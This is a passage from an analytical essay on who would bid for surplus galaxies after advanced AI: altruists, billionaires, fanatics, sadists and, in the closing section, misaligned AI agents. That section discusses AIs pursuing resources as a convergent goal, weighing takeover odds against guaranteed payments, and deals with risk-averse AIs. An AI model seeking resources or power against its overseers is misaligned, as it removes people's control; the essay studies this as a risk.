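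Wanting more copies of oneself is both self-interested and linear in resources only if a person counts every happy year of every copy as a happy year of her own. This is difficult to defend, because a holiday taken by a copy made this morning does not ease the original's toothache. But anyone who expects to survive by having their mind copied into a computer already treats one copy as themselves, so it is awkward for them to deny that other copies are also them. Even if every copy counts, one that has exactly the same experiences as another might add nothing. Copies would also have wants of their own and might claim their own shares of resources.

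A preference can affect who buys the galaxies even if it is philosophically unsound. If a rich person wants a trillion copies of herself, her money affects the market whether or not the copies benefit her.

Monuments and collections raise a similar problem. Most people who build a monument want others to see it, but the expansion of space limits who can. Light can make a round trip only to places within half the radius of the affectable universe, a region with an eighth of its volume. An owner who stayed at home could therefore never receive even a picture from about seven-eighths of the galaxies in reach. Someone could still want to own those galaxies, but she would have to value ownership itself. Such people may exist, but nobody has measured how many there are.

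### New things to buy

Critics of the idea that people run out of wants also argue that new technology keeps creating new ones. No amount of money could buy a smartphone in 1990. Growth makes people richer, which lowers the value of another unit of resources, but it also brings inventions that raise that value at every level of wealth. If the second effect keeps up with the first, people may never reach the point where more resources stop mattering to them, even if they would eventually have enough of everything now on sale.

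The usual reply is to compare owning a planet with owning half of one. Moving from a cramped flat to a good house changes daily life a lot, but it is hard to think of anything a person could do on a whole planet that they could not do on half of one.

Both sides can be right, because new wants do not always require many resources. Billions of people came to want smartphones, but each phone contains only a few hundred grams of material. New inventions would shrink the surplus only if people wanted them for themselves and each one used resources on the scale of stars. The obvious candidates are very long lives, copies of oneself and much larger minds, so the dispute over technology is largely about these.

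### People who can alter themselves

The premise that most people's preferences are satiable is fairly strong for people today if it means only that they would get little from having vastly more. Most would probably sell a distant galaxy for a modest improvement to their lives at home. The premise is weak if it means they would get nothing from having more, because the happiness data show no clear ceiling, many people care about rank, and a sizeable minority asks for as much as it can get. Most people might therefore sell their claims for little, but fewer would give them up for nothing.

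There is much less evidence about people who can change their own nature. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, suggest that some people might stay basically human while others enhance their bodies, or upload their minds and rewrite themselves into "one of a million different forms". Their point is about moral views, but it also applies to appetites. A person could remove her craving for status, or enlarge her mind so that its capacity for pleasure grew in proportion to the matter it used.

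Wealth might affect how people choose to change themselves. Someone who owns a galaxy but gets almost nothing from most of it could become a being that can enjoy all of it. Someone with very little has more reason to make herself content with little. If people followed these incentives, the largest owners would become insatiable and have no reason to sell. Surveys of people alive today provide no evidence on how many would choose this.

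## Would altruists be the main buyers?

Scope-sensitive altruists, who think helping a million beings is far better than helping a thousand, are the most hopeful candidates for the surplus. Their preferences are roughly linear, so they would keep wanting more resources, and they could buy distant galaxies cheaply if hardly anyone else wanted resources on that scale.

Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, see some reason to expect that altruists would be the main buyers. Few people today hold values that call for cosmic resources, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. People who want a bigger house or a better school for their children are not bidding against them for those resources.

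Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has sketched how such a market might work. Suppose people with 10 per cent of all wealth want vast amounts of computation in order to do good, while people with the other 90 per cent compete for status. The status-seekers might bid up land on Earth to enormous prices, or fight over the best-looking stars, and the altruists could then buy most of the computation for relatively little. This depends on which goods confer status. Greenblatt thinks computation is unlikely to become a status symbol but admits that fashion could make it one.

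### How much a small share could achieve

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of resources. In that case, other people would still decide how to use the remaining 99 per cent.

If altruists hold 1 per cent of resources, they produce more than half of the value only if each unit does over 99 times as much good in their hands as in other people's. Christiano's reasons are mostly about population. He thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, and self-interested people have little reason to create as many people as they could or to make sure those people enjoy their lives. They might instead fill the universe with machines that feel nothing. He called his own treatment of this point "mostly vague hand-waving".

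Christiano also guessed that if people with many different long-term values bargained successfully, the result would be perhaps ten times worse by his own standards than if his values prevailed, and probably not a thousand times worse. He thought that patient people would gradually gain influence, and that their long-term wishes would look much like the moral views people already profess. But he was mostly thinking of academics and intellectuals, who he acknowledged may not be typical.

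A factor of ten would fit a world where people who share his values get a tenth of the resources and he sees no value in what the others do. It would also fit a world where everyone else's projects are about a tenth as good as his.

MacAskill has arrived at a similar number. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and later raised this to between 5 and 10 per cent. His figure averages over many scenarios, including some with no bargaining, so the match may be a coincidence.

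### What people would do with the money

In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, Matthew Barnett (2023) predicts that people who can make AI do what they want will mostly use it to increase their own consumption. He notes that a typical American household devoted 3.1 per cent of its spending to gifts and charity in 2019. People are many times richer than their ancestors, yet they still mostly care about themselves, their families and their friends. Barnett expects them to settle the universe as an investment. He also doubts that a market for benevolent AI systems would develop, since customers want AI that works for them.

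Wei Dai, who writes about the long-run future, replied by asking what selfish consumption would look like in a million years. Dai expects people to have satisfied their selfish desires fairly easily by then, so most resources would go towards moral values that can absorb any amount. Competition may favour people who are good at accumulating wealth, but the winners can then choose how to use it. Barnett answered that nobody knows whether selfish wants can be satiated. He also expects most consumers to have little interest in changing their preferences through philosophy.

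Barnett and Dai could each be right about a different period. People might spend their first fortunes much as they spend their wages now, and turn to larger aims only after they have had everything else for a long time. In that case, a great deal depends on when people divide up the galaxies, because in the first few decades they would still have roughly the habits that Barnett describes.

In another exchange, Barnett disputed the idea that altruists would create far more value than anyone else. He argued that happiness is worth just as much when someone creates it for selfish reasons. Greenblatt replied that selfish people would create far fewer happy beings. The Sun's output could support about 4 × 10²⁰ people on a million watts each, so an altruist with a single star like it could support 40 billion times as many people as there would be in a population of ten billion who were content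 to enjoy their own lives. The altruist's advantage would disappear if selfish owners filled their galaxies with happy copies of themselves, because a total utilitarian would count every copy.

Selfish demand could also cause more harm than altruists could offset with 1 per cent of resources. Barnett notes that most people eat meat even though many of them dislike the suffering involved. He thinks it somewhat likely that AI systems able to suffer would be more productive or cheaper to train. If their owners tolerated that suffering as meat-eaters do now, altruists could use their own share perfectly and still consider the universe bad.

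### What the rich give away

If altruistic wants fade more slowly than selfish ones, the richest people alive should already be giving away a large part of their wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, that would earn $800 billion a year. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. In rich countries generally, Moorhouse and MacAskill find very little correlation between wealth and the proportion people give, and it may even be negative.

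Billionaires have become richer since then. City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* counts 3,428 of them in 2026, with a combined $20.1 trillion, up from $16.1 trillion the year before. The increase is eighty times the roughly $50 billion that Moorhouse and MacAskill think billionaires give in a year, though some of it comes from newcomers to the list. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino 2026) reports a lower total of $15.1 trillion. If billionaires still give about $50 billion a year, they give 5 to 7 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return, depending on which total is right.

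The 6 per cent figure leaves 94 per cent, or about $250 million a year for each billionaire, and few people can spend that much on themselves. Some of it goes in tax, and billionaires presumably reinvest most of the rest, so its eventual use is still undecided.

The Giving Pledge is a better test, because its members have said what they intend to do. Bill Gates and Warren Buffett founded it in 2010 to persuade billionaires to promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. According to Capital Research Center's *A report on the Giving Pledge*, 256 individuals, couples and families have signed.

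The Institute for Policy Studies (2025), a progressive think tank, reviewed the first fifteen years of the Giving Pledge. Of the 57 original American signers, 32 are still billionaires, and their combined wealth has risen by 283 per cent since they signed. Only one living couple from that group, John and Laura Arnold, has given away half their wealth. InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett’s Giving Pledge is 15 years old* puts their giving at $4.76 billion, mostly to their own foundation, and their remaining wealth at $2.93 billion. Eight signers who have died also kept the promise, among them Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune. Fortune (2025) reports that most of the pledgers' donations have gone to private foundations and donor-advised funds, which can hold money for years before passing it to a working charity.

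Signing the Giving Pledge also seems to be a poor guide to who gives most. George Soros never signed, but Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that he has given away 76 per cent of his wealth. Buffett, who did sign, has given away 30 per cent, although his gifts are worth more in dollars.

The record is weak evidence against the optimistic case. The pledge allows people to wait until they die, and someone who planned to give everything away later would look much like someone who liked being rich. Still, many of these people could have given away nine-tenths of their money without losing any ordinary comfort, and very few did.

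### Giving at a million times the wealth

Present giving is weak evidence of what people would do with a million times as much money. Suppose a woman gets logarithmic utility from her own consumption and now gives away 6 per cent of her wealth. How much she would give if she were that much richer depends on how quickly the marginal utility of giving falls as she gives more.

| Marginal utility of giving | Share she gives now | Share she gives when a million times richer |
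|---|---|---|
| constant | 6% | 99.9999% |
| falls as 1/√*x* | 6% | 99.6% |
| falls as 1/*x*⁰·⁹ | 6% | 22% |
| falls as 1/*x* | 6% | 6% |
| falls as 1/*x*² | 6% | 0.006% |

Some of these cases are hard to distinguish using economic history. Barnett says it is not obvious that people give a larger fraction of their income than their poorer ancestors did, which suggests something close to the fourth row. But in the third row, someone who gave 3 per cent of their income would still give less than 4 per cent after becoming ten times richer. Changes in religion, taxes and welfare spending could easily hide a shift of that size.

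Today's billionaires may also be a misleading sample. They often hold much of their wealth as stock in a company they want to keep running, so giving it away means losing control as well as money. Others may be waiting for better opportunities to give. On the other hand, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced technology to offer many more ways to spend a fortune on oneself, and a billionaire who cannot buy another thousand years of life today might buy them later.

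People can also care more about a cause than their individual giving suggests. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill discusses goods such as ending poverty, which people value a little but not enough to pay for individually. Suppose a thousand people each value a dollar of poverty relief as much as one cent for themselves. None would donate alone, but all would accept a contract under which everyone gave a dollar, because each would spend one dollar for a result worth ten dollars to them. If such contracts become easy to make and enforce, people could fund far more altruistic projects without becoming more altruistic.

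Much of this generosity would not add to the demand for galaxies, however, because ending poverty on Earth, building a hospital and protecting a forest each take a finite amount of money. Someone who gives half her income to such causes may be very altruistic and still have satiable preferences. The donors who matter for the surplus are those who would keep spending on altruistic goals after nobody on Earth needed help.

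### Counting the rivals

Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 person in *N* is altruistic when the bargaining takes place, then altruists make up about 10 in *N* of the people with approximately linear preferences. On that guess, if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists make up about 1 per cent of those who want resources without limit.

If these altruists all have linear preferences, the guess implies that about a tenth of humanity has linear preferences of some kind. That is not unreasonably high, given how many people chose the largest prize in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery survey. The next table covers the case where everyone is equally rich and people with linear preferences end up with the whole surplus. Its last column shows the advantage per unit of resources that altruists would need to create half of the value by their own standards.

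| Altruists among all people | Altruists' share of the surplus | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50% | none |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 9 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | about 100,000 times |

Altruists' share of the surplus would be ten times their share of the population, so they would get most of it only if they were more than one in twenty of the population. If they were one in a thousand, they would get the 1 per cent that Christiano thought was enough.

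Cosmic-scale wants are rarer than this today, but Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons they may spread. First, people who reflect with the help of very capable AI advisers may be much more likely to adopt linear views that do not discount the future. Second, enormous wealth would shift people's spending toward the wants that fade most slowly, and those could be selfish.

Greenblatt expects that people who reflect a great deal would become more altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful, because people may not want to follow an argument wherever it leads. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. People might use AI advisers in the same way, so a selfish person with superb advice might just become better at getting what he already wants. Even if you suspected that after countless years of moral reflection you would no longer see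 why your partner's interests should matter more to you than a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

### What altruists would buy

Even if altruists outbid everyone else, they would want very different things. Some would fill a galaxy with as many happy people as it could support. An altruist who cares mainly about preventing suffering might see little point in that and buy the galaxy to stop anyone from creating miserable beings there. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake could use it for research, and someone who values untouched nature would leave it alone.

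These differences are easy to overlook now because altruists agree on so much of the immediate work. Almost all of them want to cure diseases, since good health serves nearly every idea of a good life. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to break down as people become able to pursue exactly what they value. They compare moral reflection to walking, where people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. For example, a life designed for the most intense pleasure might become uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which would seem a failure to someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what you want.

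Altruists who agree on a moral theory could still want to use resources differently. Two classical utilitarians would both want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, but they could disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. If there are objective moral facts, careful reasoning might lead both to the same answers, though Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the truth could seem so alien that neither utilitarian would want to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions to agree on the details if there are no such facts.

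Greenblatt thinks that even if two agents both try to create good experiences, one could easily regard the other's results as a hundred times less valuable for the same amount of computation. This would weaken Christiano's judgement considerably. Suppose altruists hold 1 per cent of the surplus, divided equally among ten factions, and each faction thinks the others' projects are a hundredth as good as its own. Each faction would then value the altruists' combined share as much as it would value holding 0.11 per cent of the surplus itself. For altruists to create most of the value by that faction's standards, its projects would have to be more than about 900 times as valuable per unit of surplus as selfish ones. The threshold would be 99 times if the factions valued each other's projects as highly as their own. Factions could reduce the loss by trading, or by choosing projects that serve several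 aims at once.

Some altruists might not want every galaxy. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill discusses a theory he has been developing, the saturation view, on which variety is valuable in itself and further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. On this view, the best future contains a rich range of experiences, and filling the universe with replicas of the best life would waste much of it. How much such an altruist would bid for another galaxy depends on whether she could still think of something new to put there.

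## What about fanatics, sadists and other dangerous claimants?

In the budget model, a very rich person spends most of their money on a linear want, whether or not the want is good. They might want more converts to a religion, or more prisoners suffering for their sins. Someone selling a claim to a distant galaxy might never ask what the buyer plans to do there. If altruists could buy galaxies cheaply because few people want resources on that scale, a would-be tyrant could buy them at the same price.

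### Which of them want unlimited resources

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by the researcher David Althaus and others, describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including brutal violence. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. The essay gives the example of Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time but who stayed open to evidence and opposed violence.

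A fanatic who wants to impose one vision everywhere has no limit to what he wants, because there is always another galaxy to convert. He also cares what other owners do with their galaxies. The essay warns that fanatics may regard almost every arrangement of matter as immoral, even one full of flourishing people. A fanatic might therefore bid for galaxies only to keep others out of them, and he could not accept either side of the bargain over the Milky Way. Althaus expects this to matter more as people get richer, because once nobody needs a job, political disputes may be mostly about ultimate values, and fanatics leave little room for compromise on those. But some creeds are less ambitious. A nationalist who wants his own people to rule one country might be content with a small part of one planet.

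Malevolent actors differ from fanatics in personality rather than belief. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, define them by high levels of at least some of four traits:

- Machiavellianism, which means manipulating others for one's own ends
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration
- psychopathy, which combines callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt
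- sadism, or pleasure in other people's pain

*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* makes the same distinction between dangerous personalities and dangerous belief systems. A serial killer may have no ideology, while a suicide bomber may sacrifice his life for a cause.

A malevolent person mostly wants people nearby to obey, admire or fear him, and an empty galaxy contains nobody who could. If he filled it with worshippers, news of their devotion would take millions of years to reach him. He is therefore more likely to want to rule Earth than to want the surplus for its own sake, but a ruler of Earth might end up with the surplus anyway. As a possible exception, UmamiCuboid, a pseudonymous commenter on LessWrong, suggests that some owners would keep their galaxies so that new life there could worship them.

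Sadists who want to watch their victims are limited by their own time and attention. A sadist's want is linear only if he also values suffering that he will never see. Few people may take pleasure in such suffering, but more people consider it just. Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 1,084 people about punishing the wicked. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents agreed that people should create a hell if none exists, separately chose "forever" as the right length for unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent gave all three answers.

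The survey covered at least six countries, so each national figure comes from about 180 people on average, or fewer. It is also easy to condemn imaginary villains in a questionnaire, and many of these respondents would presumably recoil from running such a place. But even a rough result is worrying, because this want takes so few resources to satisfy. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people. Keeping them alive on a million watts each would take one part in five trillion of the Sun's output, so altruists could outbid the retributivists for every galaxy but ours and still fail to prevent this.

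### How many there are, and whether they get power

The essay on fanaticism estimates that there are 500 million to 1 billion fanatics, or 6 to 12 per cent of the world's population. The range adds up rough estimates for Christian fundamentalists (200 to 250 million), radical Muslims (about 400 million), extreme ethno-nationalists (50 to 400 million) and revolutionary communists (5 to 50 million), and allows for overlap. These estimates rely mostly on surveys about support for ideological violence. For example, about 350 million Muslims in the countries Pew surveyed supported the death penalty for leaving Islam.

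These numbers measure how many people hold alarming views, not how many would want a galaxy. Someone may support a cruel law at home and have no opinion about the rest of the universe. But even if only one in a hundred people with such views wanted a galaxy, that would be 5 to 10 million people. If one in a thousand people worldwide were altruists, there would be a similar number of them, about 8 million.

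Fanatics are much poorer than the average person. The essay counted Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together they had about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its economic output. Fanatics would therefore get more of the surplus if everyone received an equal share than if it went to whoever could pay.

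Counting malevolent people is harder. Althaus and Baumann treat malevolent traits as matters of degree, so any count depends on the cutoff. They also point out that the most dangerous people have good self-control and hide these traits. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths who were caught and imprisoned.

There is better evidence that such people can gain power. Althaus and Baumann list Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot among many dictators who clearly had elevated levels of these traits. They cite research suggesting that the traits may be more common among business, military and political leaders than among other people, perhaps because narcissists and Machiavellians are obsessed with power and good at getting it. They also note that the historical evidence is weakened because historians look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and may overlook it in leaders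 who did good. Even so, I find it hard to believe that Stalin's character was incidental to how he ruled.

Dangerous personality traits and extremist ideology often reinforce each other. People with these traits are more likely to support extremist movements, and fanatical movements give them followers who do not see what their leaders are like. These followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning, and many can later change their minds.

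Althaus and his co-authors estimate that fanatical actors were responsible for about 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, or 69 per cent of the total. They count only intentional killing, because they think it reveals what people ultimately want. A technologically advanced civilization would have few accidental famines, so its worst harms would more often be intentional.

In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist objected that respectable worldviews can also be dangerous. Between 500,000 and 1 million people died in Indonesia's anti-communist purges of 1965–66, which the United States encouraged while presenting itself as a champion of freedom. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings and that liberal states had betrayed their own principles. Another commenter pointed out that Marxists defend Marxism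 in the same way. The objection has some force, because if every atrocity by a liberal state counts as a lapse into fanaticism, the link between fanaticism and atrocity becomes partly a matter of definition. It also matters for surplus resources, since a confident, well-meaning majority with no fanatics in it could still do something terrible with a galaxy.

The essay is fairly optimistic about keeping fanatics from winning outright, because they reject evidence, which slows their science, and hate one another, which makes alliances difficult. The Nazis' nuclear programme failed partly because they dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But the Nazis built the V-2 rocket, and Stalin's Soviet Union built nuclear weapons. Fanatics can also end up with a permanent share of the universe without defeating anyone. Until now, a dictator has needed a state to do harm on a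 large scale, but a small group with an obedient and vastly capable AI might not need one.

### A model of how creeds spread

The people who hold a view today may not be the ones bargaining over galaxies later, so it matters which views spread. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests Christiano's hope that people who care about the long run will gain influence and turn out to have fairly good values. Crawford uses the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the make-up of a population changes:

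d*x*/d*t* = *x*·(*f* − *m*)

Here *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is the rate at which the group spreads and *m* is the average rate across all groups, weighted by their shares. A group's share grows when it spreads faster than average and shrinks when it spreads more slowly. A group can spread by having children or winning converts.

In the first run, altruists start at 1 per cent of the population. Crawford calls them "aligned longtermists", meaning people who care about the long run and roughly share Christiano's values. Everyone else cares mainly about the near future. The altruists spread at a rate of 1.1 and the others at 1. The initial average is therefore 1.001, and the altruists' share at first rises by about a tenth of a percentage point per unit of time. If the unit is a year, they reach 5 per cent after about 17 years and half the population after 46. Crawford gives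 seven years for reaching 5 per cent, which does not follow from these rates. If the altruists spread at a rate of 1.5 instead, they pass 10 per cent within five years and reach 60 per cent in about ten.

Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who start at only 0.2 per cent but spread at 1.8, which is 20 per cent faster than the altruists' 1.5. The equation gives these shares:

| Time | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
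|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | less than 0.01% |

The altruists peak at just over 20 per cent of the population, when the fanatics already make up half. By time 20 the altruists are almost back to their starting share. Their share grows while there are plenty of uncommitted people to win over, then shrinks once most of the population belongs to a group that spreads faster than they do.

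Others would be little safer if the fanatics started with fewer members. If only eight people in the whole world were fanatics at first, they would still overtake the altruists, at about time 54 instead of time 5. With constant rates, the fastest-spreading group eventually overtakes all the others, whatever its initial size.

But real movements do not spread at constant rates. Ku Klux Klan membership fell from between 3 and 5 million in the 1920s to a few thousand today, according to estimates in the essay on fanaticism. Crawford notes that fanatical movements tend to grow quickly in times of fear and crisis. He finds it implausible that any of them would persistently stay ahead of the altruists, and equally implausible that altruists would always spread faster than every fanatical group.

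Recruitment may also slow because the easiest people to persuade join first. Suppose the altruists in the first run started with the same lead of 0.1, but it halved with every unit of time. They would always spread faster than everyone else but never exceed about 1.2 per cent of the population.

A movement that grows steadily can overtake rivals that surge and collapse, as one of Crawford's runs shows. Altruists start at 5 per cent of the population and spread at a steady rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups share the rest, and they take turns spreading at 2 while the other nine spread at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but each group's average rate is only 0.92. After one full cycle, the altruists make up more than nine-tenths of the population.

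This is reassuring only if nobody makes a permanent decision during a surge. If people divided up the galaxies at time 5 in the earlier run, the altruists would still be slightly ahead of the fanatics. At time 12, the fanatics would outnumber them seven to one. Crawford adds that altruists may hesitate to make anything permanent, because they worry that they might be wrong or might want something different after more reflection. Fanatics have no such doubts, so they are more likely to use a temporary lead.

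Crawford models a group's total influence as its size multiplied by the average influence of its members. Altruists may have more influence per person because they judge evidence better and cooperate more easily, while fanatics may have more because they are willing to seize power. Nobody knows how to estimate these quantities centuries ahead, and Crawford does not claim to. His model is mainly useful for challenging confidence that the right people will win.

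### Letting dogmatic believers own galaxies

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The scenario's epilogue also divides up space. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the epilogue would turn the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI into permanent property rights over cosmic resources.

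The commenter UmamiCuboid objected that about a quarter of the world is Muslim and many other people are fundamentalists or secular fanatics of some kind, so giving them large parts of the universe seemed a bad idea. This conflates believers with fanatics. Althaus and his co-authors stress that the vast majority of Muslims are peaceful, and even their high estimate counts only about one Muslim in five as a fanatic. But that is still about a twentieth of the world's people, and a twentieth of the universe is about a billion galaxies, so the worry remains.

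One reply was that dogmatic settlers would probably not keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years, and that over a billion years their descendants might create something good that nobody can now imagine. The first claim fits the historical record, in which no large religion has kept all its beliefs and practices unchanged for even two thousand years.

Wei Dai answered that AI could stop the drift. Once believers can tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, at least one of the world's billions of believers will do it, and others may then copy him to prove their own devotion. UmamiCuboid expects this to be the normal outcome, because many fundamentalists already learn to avoid anything that might make them question their faith. *David Althaus's Shortform* suggests that some fanatics who learned the truth would rather use advanced AI to make reality match their beliefs than give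 those beliefs up, so a believer who discovered that there was no hell could build one.

I think Wei Dai has the stronger argument, for a reason that resembles Crawford's model. A community that perfectly locks in its creed can never undo that, whereas drift is reversible. If each community had a 1 per cent chance per century of locking in its creed, about 63 per cent would have done so after ten thousand years. Some would lock in a creed that had already become gentler, so early drift could still do some good. But the argument from drift works only if nearly every community keeps refusing to lock in its creed for as long as communities exist.

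The other reply appealed to toleration. People used to fight wars over religion, each side convinced that the other's victory would be terrible, and agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most alternatives. UmamiCuboid doubted this, citing the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, which left the country's women much worse off.

Toleration between owners protects them from one another, which matters because a war over values between galactic powers could be worse than anything a dogmatic owner does at home. But it does nothing for the people who live under that owner. A right to leave would help some of them, although the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and a child whose AI tutor has taught her only one creed may never want to leave.

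Excluding fanatics from ownership is also dangerous, because somebody would have to decide whose beliefs were too dogmatic, and fanatics would want that power. UmamiCuboid would prefer to hand the decisions to a well-designed superintelligent AI, but concedes that this would be harder to sell politically. People would also have to agree on what made the AI well designed.

### Bans on torture and slavery

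The AI 2040 scenario tries to limit the damage by forbidding torture and slavery on everyone's property. This is an appealing minimum standard because most owners could obey it while giving up almost nothing, people with very different moral views could support it, and it would directly forbid what sadists and the builders of hells want. UmamiCuboid considers such rules badly defined and nowhere near sufficient.

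Exceptions in a law can permit some of the harm it is meant to prevent. The Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution abolished slavery except as a punishment for crime, and the United Nations convention against torture does not cover pain that results only from lawful sanctions. Someone who wants the wicked to suffer forever would call that suffering a lawful punishment, so a ban meant to stop him could have no such exception.

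A ban on torture would also fail to prevent suffering that nobody intends. In examples from Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, where most would die painfully soon after birth. Scientists might simulate the evolution of whole species in such detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. Useful computer programs might suffer while they worked. The owner in each case could be a nature lover or a researcher with no cruel intent. The essay puts the chance that space colonization would increase total suffering at about 70 per cent, before allowing for any compromise with people who want to reduce it. That number is a personal guess, but the examples do not depend on it.

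Lawmakers could write a broader rule against creating minds that suffer badly, but they would need to know which programs are conscious and how much pain a worthwhile life may contain. The rule might also cover farmers, conservationists and parents, so it would attract much more opposition than a ban on torture.

Any rules would also have to be enforced on distant owners. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers sending superintelligent surveillance with every spacecraft. Even very good enforcement could leave a lot of misery. If the rules failed at only one star in a trillion, they would still fail at roughly ten billion stars across the affectable universe, each able to power more minds than have ever lived. A ban could also make threats of torture less credible, but only where people expected someone to enforce it.

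An owner could obey all these rules and still waste a galaxy by most people's standards, for example by filling it with machines that recite one prayer. UmamiCuboid counts this lost value as a serious harm in itself. A total utilitarian would agree, while someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might be relieved. Rules that required owners to do something worthwhile would have to define "worthwhile", and fanatics would want to influence the definition.

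## Would AI agents claim the surplus?

AI systems might compete with people for the galaxies on their own behalf if they can hold money, make contracts or take resources by force. Developers cannot precisely control what goals an AI system ends up with, so some future AIs may be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers never intended.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

An AI needs computers and electricity whether it wants to prove theorems, cure diseases or make paperclips. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any goal therefore gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, and Bostrom later developed the argument. Researchers call resource acquisition a convergent instrumental goal because it is a means to many different final goals. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) adds that training will probably reinforce this tendency, since many training tasks will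 require AIs to acquire resources.

An agent with an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, never has enough resources. *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several reasons to doubt that even an AI with modest goals would leave the surplus alone. One is that an AI will probably have many wants. As in the budget model, a single insatiable want could absorb the rest of the universe, even if one nuclear power plant could satisfy all the others.

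An AI might also want more resources to make sure of a goal it has already achieved. In the supplement's example, an AI wants only to paint a particular car red. It could use extra energy to keep checking the colour, build defences in case somebody tries to paint the car blue, and prepare for aliens who could arrive in millions of years.

But this AI might not fight for the galaxies. Suppose that with one star's energy it can be 99.9 per cent sure that the car will stay red. The other stars can add at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the AI would reject any plan to seize them that posed a greater risk than that to the car's colour. It would also sell them cheaply. An AI that could take everything without risk would not have this reason to hold back.

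*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even a fully satisfiable AI could be very bad for people. The AI might see them as a threat because they could build a rival AI. It would also start on Earth, and stripping Earth's resources first might be the easiest way to reach other solar systems. Similarly, chimpanzees are endangered even though many humans care about them, because humans also want land and wood.

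### A small share or a chance at everything

How much an AI would accept instead of trying to take over depends on how quickly its wants are satisfied as it gets more resources. Suppose it can either accept a guaranteed amount of resources or try to seize 20 billion equally valuable galaxies and get nothing if it fails. The table shows the smallest guaranteed amount that would stop it from trying.

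| The AI's goal | Payment if takeover has a 1% chance | Payment if takeover has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 million galaxies | 10 billion galaxies |
| Linear up to a billion galaxies, then full | 10 million galaxies | 500 million galaxies |
| Logarithmic, ln(1 + galaxies) | a quarter of a galaxy | 141,000 galaxies |
| Linear up to one galaxy, then full | a hundredth of a galaxy | half a galaxy |
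| Strongly risk-averse | about $1 | about $69 |

The second row shows that a bounded goal can still take a great deal of resources to satisfy. The logarithmic AI settles for little when it would probably lose, but asks for a lot when it has an even chance of winning.

The last row uses the utility function that Forethought recommends training AIs to approximate:

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* is 0.01. Utility can never exceed 1 and reaches 0.98 at about $394, so owning the rest of the universe would add at most 0.02. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion because the agent accepts the same gambles however rich it becomes.

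An AI may also doubt that people will pay. In Forethought's main example, the AI thinks a takeover has a 50 per cent chance of success and an offer of payment has a 51 per cent chance of being honest. The risk-averse AI would cooperate for about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. At the same odds, an AI that values resources linearly would demand 98 per cent of the universe.

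The deal fails if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Because the AI's utility has a ceiling, the value it places on a large enough prize depends almost entirely on the probability of getting it, so offering more money cannot make up for its doubt that people will pay. Forethought accepts that this rules out deals with AIs powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning. It hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs and pay them to help make their successors safe.

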